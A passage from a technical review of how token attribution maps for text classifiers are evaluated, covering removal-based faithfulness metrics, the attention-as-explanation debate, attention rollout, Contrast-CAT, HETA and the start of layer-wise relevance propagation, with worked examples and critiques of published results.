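$$\frac{(0.97-0.60)+(0.97-0.52)+(0.97-0.50)+(0.97-0.50)}{4} = \frac{1.76}{4} = 0.44$$

The same calculation gives Map B 0.135, because three of its four removals have almost no effect. Under LeRF, where a low value is better, Map A gets 0.025 and Map B gets 0.32. Researchers then average over many texts. Papers don't all use the name for the same number. Han and colleagues use it for the average fall at a single removal level, and then take the area under those values from 10% to 90%.

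They also report a measure called log-odds, which they trace to Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) among others:

$$\mathrm{LOdds}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\tilde{y}_i}{y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the probability of the class for text $i$, and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the probability after the top $k$% of tokens are removed. Despite its name, this measure is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, not of odds. The difference matters for confident classifiers. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the measure by only 0.009, while the true log-odds fall by 2.3. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 changes it by 2.3, so a few texts whose probability falls by a large factor can outweigh all the others in an average.

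*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, introduced the two measures that NLP researchers probably know best. Its datasets cover sentiment analysis and question answering, among other tasks, and include evidence marked by people, which allows separate tests of plausibility. For the faithfulness of a set $r$ of highlighted tokens, it uses

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

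Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted tokens are kept, so lower is better. If "slow" is the only highlighted token, comprehensiveness is 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 and sufficiency is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a point on the MoRF curve, and sufficiency to a point on the LeRF curve.

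The number of highlighted tokens is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several choices. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows them, using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These levels suit long documents, but in a short text such as "It is very slow." the first three each amount to less than one token.

Zhao and Aletras use versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that correct for how far the probability can fall. In the five-token example, if an empty text gives 0.50, removing tokens can lower the probability by at most about 0.47. Removing "slow" lowers it by 0.37, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.79. Normalised sufficiency is 0.85. Zhao and Aletras reversed the direction of sufficiency, so higher scores are better on both measures.

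Papers on layer-wise relevance propagation have their own measures. Bakish and colleagues report AUAC and AU-MSE under two protocols from the 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues, which also introduced CP-LRP. The "generation" protocol starts with every token masked and restores the most relevant tokens first. The "pruning" protocol starts with the full text and masks the least relevant tokens first. AUAC is the area under the curve of the model's output for the class, and higher is better. AU-MSE is the area under the curve of the squared difference between the outputs for the partial text and the full text, and lower is better.

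If both protocols use the same ranking, they leave the same tokens visible at each stage. This is consistent with the similar AUAC scores of AttnLRP on a Llama 2 model, which are 0.779 under generation and 0.777 under pruning. The protocols differ if pruning removes the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first, because tokens that are strong counter-evidence then stay in the text until late.

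The next table applies the measures to the invented probabilities above. Published AU-MSE values are much larger, often between 4 and 12 on film reviews, so they must be computed from raw class scores, not probabilities.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.44 | 0.135 | Higher |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.025 | 0.32 | Lower |
| LOdds, one token removed | −0.48 | −0.01 | Lower |
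| Comprehensiveness, one token | 0.37 | 0.01 | Higher |
| Sufficiency, one token | 0.07 | 0.47 | Lower |
| AUAC | 0.945 | 0.65 | Higher |
| AU-MSE | 0.001 | 0.14 | Lower |

All seven agree here because Map B is so bad, but they can easily disagree on better maps. For "It is very slow but beautiful.", a map that ranks "very slow" first and "beautiful" last keeps the probability of "negative" higher than it is for the full text during most of the generation protocol, which improves AUAC but worsens AU-MSE. Such conflicts occur in practice. For instance, whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP ranks higher depends on the test.

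### Texts with holes

Removing "very" and "slow" from the review leaves BERT with "It is." Few film reviews look like that, so BERT had little chance to learn how to classify one. Its score may have fallen because the evidence is missing or because the input is strange. Zhao and Aletras think a model is unlikely to process such a text the same way as the original. If they are right, the test can mislead about what the original prediction depended on.

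Feng and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model can make the same prediction, and stay confident in it, when the text is cut to a few words that make no sense to a person. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that unfamiliar input may partly explain their own results for heavily masked transcripts, and cite 2021 work on the problem by Hase and colleagues. For their ordinary BERT classifier, masking the top 5% of tokens lowered the predicted probability of dementia by 0.026, but masking the top 50% lowered it by only 0.007. If the extra tokens also supported the prediction, as the map implied, the fall should have been larger.

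The damage from removing tokens depends on which tokens are removed, as well as how many. Deleting "is" breaks a sentence's grammar in a way that deleting "very" does not, so the damage may not cancel out in a comparison even if every map loses the same number of tokens. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also divides each score by the score of a random baseline, so that a value above 1 means better than random. This helps account for the average damage, but a map that happens to favour grammatical words could still beat the baseline without finding any evidence.

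#### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to address this problem. A tester computes maps for the whole dataset, masks the top-ranked tokens in every text, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures how much accuracy falls. Masked texts are no longer unfamiliar inputs because the new model was trained on them.

But the maps explain the original model, not the retrained one. For the classifier that relies on "runtime", a faithful map highlights that word, so the tester masks it everywhere and retrains. The new classifier learns from words like "slow" instead and may do nearly as well. Accuracy then barely falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted tokens carry information that a model can't get elsewhere in the text, not whether they drove the original prediction.

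Recursive ROAR, by Madsen and colleagues, reduces this problem. The tester masks a small share of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new maps for the retrained model and masks the tokens that those maps rank highest. In the example, the tester masks "runtime" in the first round and "slow" in the next, and then accuracy falls. This procedure scores the attribution method more fairly, but the score now depends on maps of several models, and the procedure still doesn't test any single map of the original classifier.

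Retraining has two further drawbacks. First, the new model can learn to predict the class from the positions of the masks. If a method tends to mask the end of negative reviews and the beginning of positive ones, for example, accuracy can stay high for a reason unrelated to the words. Second, retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing five methods at nine removal levels with five random seeds would need 225 training runs.

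#### Models trained to accept masks

Another solution from Madsen and colleagues is to fine-tune the classifier on a mix of whole texts and texts with randomly chosen tokens masked. Masked texts are then ordinary inputs for the classifier, so the tester can use any removal measure on the same model that made the prediction.

For a new classifier, this seems the best option. Such a model can learn to fall back on the class frequencies in the training data when the evidence is gone, so "no evidence" has a meaning that it doesn't have in an ordinary classifier. The tester can also judge one map of one text, which isn't possible with ROAR.

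Training on masked texts doesn't help test a classifier that is already in use, because the training changes the model. A classifier trained on texts where "slow" is often masked will probably learn to use more of the surrounding words, so its maps may differ from those of the ordinary classifier. Random masking also rarely removes every sentiment word while leaving everything else intact, which is what a tester would do when following a good map. For a Llama-type model, a developer would also have to add a mask token and train the model to interpret it.

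### Removing part of a token

Zhao and Aletras tried to soften the damage instead. In their version, a tester leaves every token in place but sets some entries of its embedding to zero. The more important a token is according to the map, the more entries it loses in the test of comprehensiveness and the more it keeps in the test of sufficiency. If $a_i$ is the token's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of keeping each entry is

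$$q_i = \begin{cases} 1-a_i & \text{for Soft-NC (comprehensiveness)} \\ a_i & \text{for Soft-NS (sufficiency)} \end{cases}$$

If "slow" has a score of 0.9 and its embedding has 768 entries, Soft-NC keeps about 77 of them and Soft-NS keeps about 691. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the normalised measures that remove whole tokens.

Soft removal also uses the sizes of the scores, not just their order. Suppose two maps both put "like" and "movie" in the top two, but one scores them 0.9 and 0.2 and the other 0.5 and 0.4. Removing the top two tokens gives both maps the same result, but soft removal can give them different results.

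To test whether the soft measures are better, Zhao and Aletras paired each real map with a random map of the same text and calculated how often a measure gave the real one the better score, which they call diagnosticity. They used five attribution methods and four tasks, including film-review sentences and news topics, with BERT and two related models.

| Measure | Average diagnosticity |
|---|---|
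| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.394 |
| Soft-NC | 0.529 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.349 |
| Soft-NS | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, and Zhao and Aletras conclude that they are more effective. However, only Soft-NC scores above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, and only slightly. Ties may explain part of the low values, since only a strict win counts and the formulas replace negative falls with zero. Many of the real maps may also have been no better than random ones. Diagnosticity can't distinguish between these explanations, because it is based on the assumption that real maps are more faithful than random ones.

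The measures also rank the methods differently. DeepLIFT scores tokens by how far the network's activations differ from those for a reference input. Of the five methods, it has the highest diagnosticity under Soft-NC (0.561) and the second-lowest under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372).

A more basic flaw in the soft measures is that a map with no information can get the best possible score, 1, on both. If a map gives every token a score of 1, Soft-NS keeps every entry of every embedding, so the prediction doesn't change and the map gets 1. Soft-NC removes every entry, so the prediction falls as far as it can and the map again gets 1.

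### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan noticed the general form of this problem: maps with higher average scores keep more of the text in the sufficiency test and lose more of it in the comprehensiveness test. Their remedy is to bring all maps to the same average before testing them. With scores between 0 and 1, they raise each score to a power $\alpha$ and choose $\alpha$ so that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

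where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that the test should keep on average. Suppose a map gives "slow" 0.9, "very" 0.3 and the other three tokens 0.1 each, an average of 0.3. For $\pi = 0.5$, the power is about 0.48 and the scores become 0.95, 0.56 and 0.33. The ranking is the same as before, but "slow" now has about three times the score of "is" instead of nine times, so the test no longer judges the original proportions.

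They repeat this for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random samples for each text and value, and report the area under the resulting curve. Their version also differs from Zhao and Aletras's because it keeps or zeroes each token's embedding as a whole, which brings back the holes that soft removal was supposed to avoid.

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on two collections of film reviews, a set of yes-or-no questions and two text-generation tasks. The models classify from a prompt, and the test compares their probabilities for every possible next token before and after removal. Huang and Chan compare seven established methods, a random map and their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. These are the results for sufficiency on IMDB reviews with Llama. The two score columns use different scales, so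 only the order of the methods within each column can be compared.

| Method | Words kept on average, original test | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random map | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.401 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
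| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

The original comparison was unfair because the top two maps kept three to ten times as many words as the others. Controlling for the number of words kept moves attention from eighth place to third, while layer gradient × activation, which applies input times gradient to a layer's activations, drops from third to joint last. The top two maps, one of which is random, keep their places.

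The random map also does well when scores are averaged over all five datasets. On controlled Soft-NS with Llama, it scores 0.379, ahead of all seven established methods, the best of which score 0.339. On controlled Soft-NC with Mistral, it comes first with 0.548, against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on more of the text, so random removal does more harm. They also argue that their measures don't simply favour spread-out maps, because the random map is the most spread out and does poorly. But with Llama it ranks second of nine on both measures, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

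In their own deletion test, they remove tokens in steps of 5% and record how often the predicted class changes. Averaged over the three classification tasks with Llama, the random map comes last, even though the same kind of map beats seven established methods in another removal test.

A further experiment by Huang and Chan suggests why. They stored the attention weights from the original text and made the model reuse them for the damaged text, so that the damage couldn't change which tokens attend to which. The random map then fell to last place on average Soft-NS for both models (0.482 with Llama and 0.476 with Mistral), and Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh. Much of the earlier ranking thus seems to reflect how the models' attention shifts when the text is damaged. That shift isn't necessarily an artefact, since a word can matter because it changes where a model attends. Still, a test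 needs more justification if random maps do well on it.

Controlled Soft-NC measures the change in output relative to the change caused by zeroing the entire input. On the yes-or-no questions with Llama, it is 2.46 for Grad-ELLM and 2.38 for the random map. Removing some of the words therefore changed the output more than twice as much as removing all of them, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence. These high scores also make this dataset dominate the five-dataset average.

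The order of the methods is also unclear with a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Attention has the best average Soft-NS (0.619), Grad-ELLM is fifth of eight, and the random map is last (0.510).

### Selecting maps with the test that scores them

Some methods also use removal tests to build a map. They generate many candidate maps for a text, remove the top tokens of each, and keep the candidates that cause the largest falls in the classifier's score. Contrast-CAT does this, then averages the maps it kept. If researchers evaluate the finished map with a removal test, that test is not independent, because the method selected the candidates with the same kind of test.

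The effect can be large. Suppose that a method generates 30 random rankings of the five tokens in "It is very slow." Each ranking has a one-in-five chance of putting "slow" first, so the chance that at least one does is 99.9%, and a deletion test will pick it out. The method would then look excellent in a comparison based on AOPC, even though its rankings are random.

The selected map isn't necessarily wrong. It ranks "slow" first, and "slow" does drive the classifier's score in that example. Searching for the tokens whose removal matters is a legitimate way to produce a map, much as leave-one-out is. But the map's high score on the removal test doesn't show that the gradients or activations behind the candidates are a good guide to the prediction, because the high score may come from the selection. The selection will also be influenced by any oddities in how the model handles text with tokens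 removed. If deleting "is" happens to confuse BERT badly, the search will favour a map that highlights "is", and that map will score well on the removal test for the same reason.

A fair comparison would give the other methods the same number of candidates and the same selection step. Researchers could also score the maps on a model with planted evidence, where they know the answer in advance. Replacing tokens with real words instead of masks in the scoring test would reduce the overlap, but the method would still have had a chance to try removals on the same text.

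Grad-ELLM has a milder version of the problem. It combines information from several layers of the network. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, and their main results use the number that did best for each dataset and model. They chose it with the same controlled measures they use to compare Grad-ELLM with other methods. With Llama, Grad-ELLM's average Soft-NS is only slightly higher than the random map's (0.401 against 0.379), so picking the best of five settings could account for some of that lead. They could avoid this by choosing the number of layers on one set of texts and reporting scores on another. That wouldn't help a method that selects a map for each text, because it has to run its removals on the text it is explaining.

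## Attention weights and activations as sources of relevance

Several of the methods in those tests start from attention weights. A transformer computes these for every text as shares that sum to one, so they look like a ready-made relevance map. The simplest map, raw attention, uses the classification token's weights in the last layer, usually averaged over the heads.

### What the weights leave out

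A token's contribution through attention depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. Suppose that in one head the separator token has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "slow" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.05 and "slow" one of length 0.4, so "slow" contributes more despite its lower weight. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed value vector.

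Attention weights also omit the residual connection and the feed-forward layers. By the last layer, the vector at "slow" mixes information from the whole review, so a high weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean a high weight on the word itself.

Attention weights don't depend on the class. The model computes them before the classification head, so the maps for "negative" and "positive" are identical. Han and colleagues checked this by correlating each method's token rankings for two different classes. For raw attention, the correlation was 1.00 on all their datasets. The weights also can't be below zero, so the map can't show "beautiful" as evidence against the label "negative".

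Attention weights sometimes reveal little about a model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a certain word. In cases with a strong pull toward the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention share of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way.

### The dispute of 2019

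The argument over whether attention explains predictions began with older networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector $h_t$ per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the average determines the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

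Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $\theta$ contains learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. They trained such models on seven binary classification datasets and several question-answering and inference tasks.

They first compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On IMDB, the average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A value of 0.37 means two rankings order about 68% of word pairs the same way. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

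They then kept every $h_t$ but shuffled the weights randomly among the words 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even if one word had originally held most of the weight. An exception was a set of hospital records in which the model had to recognise diabetes. Shuffling changed the positive predictions a lot there, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

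Finally, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's vectors are the cause. The vector for "was" can contain information about "waste", because the network reads the whole review before it computes attention weights. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65.

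Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with replaced weights because the trained model would not itself have produced those weights. The search for replacement weights is also run separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights and has only one output to preserve, which makes it unsurprising that it finds alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

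They proposed four tests on the classification tasks:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On news topics the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and its weights couldn't explain much. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies without any adversary. On film-review sentences it was fairly stable, but for patients without diabetes it varied a lot.
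- They gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simple network that sees each word without context. On IMDB this network reached an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. On IMDB it kept an F1 score of 0.906 while its attention moved a distance of 0.405 from the original, on a scale that ends at 0.69.

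The last test supports Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such alternatives exist and should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation. But when they gave the simple network more extreme adversarial weights, its F1 score on IMDB was only 0.700, and they conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful that the adversarial weights lack.

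That conclusion seems right as a claim about the words. If a network without context can use the weights, they favour words that are informative about sentiment in general, but the BiLSTM may still have based a particular prediction on something else.

Later work didn't settle the matter. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can tell whether very different weights are a trick or a second valid explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and inference but didn't get different attention, so the ease of finding alternatives may be partly specific to binary classification. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) recommends extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention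 patterns.

Neither side disputes that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The likely reason is that a BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer weights them. BERT mixes it again in each of twelve layers, so its last-layer weights should be at least as hard to trace back to individual words.

### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to trace that mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the network as a set of paths from the input tokens to the last layer. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it, and a token's relevance is the sum over all its paths. To allow for the residual connection, each token also passes half of its content to itself. For layer $l$, with attention matrix $A^l$ averaged over the heads,

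$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5A^l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^2\hat{A}^1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the number of layers. Take a network with two layers and three tokens, in the order classification token, "very", "slow". Each row of the invented attention matrices below contains the weights with which one token draws on all three:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

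Raw attention uses only the top row of $A^2$ and gives "very" 0.6 and "slow" 0.2. Adding the residual connections and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.37 & 0.27 & 0.36 \\ 0.08 & 0.49 & 0.43 \\ 0.18 & 0.32 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

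The top row now gives "slow" 0.36 and "very" 0.27. "Slow" reaches the classification token directly in the first layer ($0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$), through the position of "very" ($0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$), and through its own position ($0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$). Raw attention does not include the first two paths.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies the running time by sixteen.

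Rollout still ignores the values, the feed-forward layers and the class. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, although the real proportions depend on the vectors and differ between tokens. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's internal vectors develop. In the deletion tests by Han and colleagues, rollout did worse than raw attention for BERT on three of four review datasets and about equally well on the fourth. This suggests that tracing attention paths doesn't help much if the attention weights are a poor measure of what passes along them.

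### Bringing in the class

Chefer and colleagues kept the product over layers but replaced the attention weights in it. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a class and pass its score backward with a version of LRP, which gives every attention weight a relevance.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply relevance and gradient for each weight in each head, and set negative products to zero.
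4. Average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
5. Multiply the resulting matrices of all layers and read off the classification token's row.

In symbols, with $\nabla A^l$ for the gradients, $R^l$ for the relevances and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$\bar{A}^l = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A^l \odot R^l)^+\big]$$

The gradient makes the relevance scores depend on the class, because an attention weight that raises the score for "negative" may lower the score for "positive". In the comparison by Han and colleagues, using the gradient reduced the correlation between the rankings for two classes from 1.00 to between 0.06 and 0.34.

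Dropping negative products hides counter-evidence and can also overstate relevance. If one head contributes 0.4 and another −0.4 for the same pair of tokens, the two effects cancel, but replacing the negative product with zero gives an average of 0.2.

For text, Chefer and colleagues tested their method only on film reviews in which people had marked the evidence. Their maps matched the marks better than maps from five other methods, which supports plausibility. In their removal tests, which used images, using only the layer closest to the output made the results slightly worse. This single-layer version still beat raw attention from the same layer, whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first, so combining relevance and gradients helps even without multiplying the layers. It beat rollout only when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Deletion tests by Han and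 colleagues also support Chefer and colleagues' method on text, where it scored 0.458 on IMDB against 0.339 for rollout.

### Activations times gradients

AttCAT, by Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, starts from the activations, the vectors that each layer produces for each token. It multiplies a token's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation, adds up the entries, weights the sum by the attention that the token receives, and adds the results for all layers:

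$$r_i = \sum_l \hat{\alpha}_i^l \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^l} \odot A_i^l\right)_j$$

In this formula and the next, $A_i^l$ is the activation of token $i$ in layer $l$, not an attention matrix, and $\hat{\alpha}_i^l$ is the token's averaged attention weight in that layer. The method without that weight is called CAT. It amounts to input times gradient at every layer instead of only at the embeddings. The activations include what the value vectors and feed-forward layers contributed, and the gradient depends on the class.

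However, the method attributes everything at the position of "slow" to that word, although the activation there also contains information from other words. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in the BiLSTM. The method isn't useful at the last layer of a classifier like BERT's. Only the classification token's vector goes to the classification head, so the gradients at all other positions are zero.

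### Subtracting other texts

Han and colleagues see a different weakness. Much of an activation has nothing to do with the class, and multiplying by gradients doesn't fully remove it. Contrast-CAT therefore subtracts the activation $R_i^l$ at the same position in a reference text before multiplying:

$$r_i = \sum_l \hat{\alpha}_i^l \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^l} \odot (A_i^l - R_i^l)\right)_j$$

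Suppose the tokens "it" and "slow" have activations (5, 0.1) and (2, 0.8), and the gradient is (0.2, 0.8) for both. AttCAT's product is then 1.08 for "it" and 1.04 for "slow". If the reference text has activations (5, 0) and (2, −0.5) at the same positions, subtracting them first changes the products to 0.08 and 1.04. The subtraction removes the large first entries because they are the same in both texts.

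A reference text must have a predicted probability below 0.001 for the class that the map explains. For "It is very slow." and the class "negative", one reference is "It is a whole lot of fun". "Slow" is then paired with "whole" only because each is the fourth word in its text. The reference works like the baseline in integrated gradients, except that it is a real text from another class. The map therefore explains why the review is negative rather than positive, not why it is negative rather than neutral.

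A single reference may share irrelevant features with the review, or lack them by accident, so Contrast-CAT stores 30 references per class and makes a map with each. Its deletion filter keeps only maps whose average fall in probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean. If these falls were normally distributed, about five of the 30 maps would pass.

#### Results

The main experiments use the smaller BERT on Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews, SST2 (film-review sentences) and IMDB, with up to 2,000 test texts from each. Further experiments use DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These are the areas under the AOPC values for BERT, with the most relevant tokens removed first. TIS masks groups of tokens and measures the change in the output.

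| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| CAT | 0.482 | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.632 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT beats the second-best method by an average factor of 1.30. The factor for log-odds is 2.25, but it is less meaningful because it depends on where the scale's zero lies. The formula gives negative log-odds when probabilities fall, yet the published values are positive, so they must have been shifted or rescaled.

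The choice of references matters. With references from the same class as the review, the average AOPC over the four datasets drops from 0.696 to 0.129, as one would expect if the subtraction removes the evidence itself. With random references it is 0.519, about the same as AttCAT's 0.526. The random version seems to have replaced the whole procedure, including the filter, so the references may not account for all of its drop.

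Another ablation separates the parts of the method:

| Version | Average AOPC |
|---|---|
| CAT, no subtraction | 0.502 |
| 30 references | 0.506 |
| AttCAT, no subtraction | 0.526 |
| 30 references and attention | 0.556 |
| 30 references, attention and filter | 0.696 |

Subtracting the references raises the score modestly, by 0.004 without attention and 0.030 with it, while the filter adds 0.140. Without the filter, Contrast-CAT would lead TIS, the strongest competitor on average, by only about 4%. A stricter filter also raises the score on every dataset. Most of the reported advantage could therefore come from the overlap between the filter and the test that scores the maps.

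One of the baselines also looks wrong, and a sign error seems likely. It multiplies attention weights by their gradients, without LRP, and its average AOPC is only 0.071 when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, but 0.689 when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first. Flipping the signs would reverse the ranking and swap these two numbers, so the map would nearly match Contrast-CAT's 0.696 without any references or filter. On AG News, a set of news articles, the flipped map would still trail Contrast-CAT, with 0.379 against 0.434.

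With Llama 2, the average factors are 1.74 for AOPC and 1.66 for log-odds. But raw attention and rollout have scores identical to three decimals on every dataset with this model, which shouldn't happen with two different methods, so these baselines also need checking. When the least relevant tokens are removed first, raw attention beats Contrast-CAT on Amazon reviews (0.217 against 0.233, where lower is better).

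### HETA and second derivatives

Newer methods mostly target language models that predict the next token. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan tested on prompted classification, is one of them. Another is HETA, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. It explains the log-probability of a generated token, not a class score, and combines three quantities for each input token:

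$$r_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

$M_i$ is a version of rollout that follows only paths to the prediction position and multiplies them by the lengths of the transformed value vectors, much as Kobayashi and colleagues suggested. $S_i$ measures curvature through second derivatives, to catch effects that gradients miss in flat regions. $K_i$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when token $i$ is masked, so it is close to a leave-one-out score. The main experiments set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

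Because $M_i$ multiplies everything else, a token with little attention flow gets a low score even if masking it changes the prediction a lot. So HETA still depends on rollout being roughly right. Pramanik and colleagues report that removing $M_i$ makes the results worse, which suggests $M_i$ carries some information.

On a task that requires linking distant words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, against 2.05 for the next-best method and 0.41 for rollout. Soft-NC damages the embeddings of highly scored tokens, and $K_i$ already measures the effect of masking them, so HETA should have some advantage on this metric. Pramanik and colleagues also measure how much of a map's relevance falls on the passage that contains the answer, minus the amount on an unrelated passage. They state that each map's relevance adds up to one, and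 HETA's scores are never negative, so this difference can't exceed 1. The published values for HETA lie between 4.25 and 5.10, so they must be on some other scale.

None of these experiments involves text classification. HETA could explain a prompted classifier by taking a label word such as "negative" as the generated token, but it would then explain only that word's probability, including anything that made all the label words more likely. In addition to the second derivatives, it needs a separate run with each token masked. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second derivatives only in the last six layers.

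## How relevance propagation divides a class score among tokens

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backward through the network. At each operation, a rule divides the relevance of the outputs among the inputs, until the relevance reaches the token embeddings. A token's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's entries. Because LRP has a rule for every operation, it includes the feed-forward layers, which attention maps leave out. It also avoids attributing everything at a position to the token at that position, as methods based on activations do.

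Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Arras and colleagues first applied it to text in 2016, with a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Such networks consist mostly of linear layers and simple activation functions, so the original rules were enough. A transformer also multiplies computed quantities together and uses softmax functions, which makes the choice of rules harder. An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), stopped before the input tokens because it was only meant to score attention heads. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed CP-LRP, which reaches the tokens but skips part of the attention computation. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues added rules for that part in *AttnLRP* (2024).

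### Conservation and the epsilon rule

Conservation means that the total relevance is the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{l-1} = \sum_j R_j^{l}$$

Let $R_j^l$ be the relevance of unit $j$ in layer $l$. If the total relevance $\sum_j R_j^l$ is the same in every layer, from the output down to the input tokens, the token scores add up to the class score.

For linear layers, the standard choice is the epsilon rule. It divides each output's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that output:

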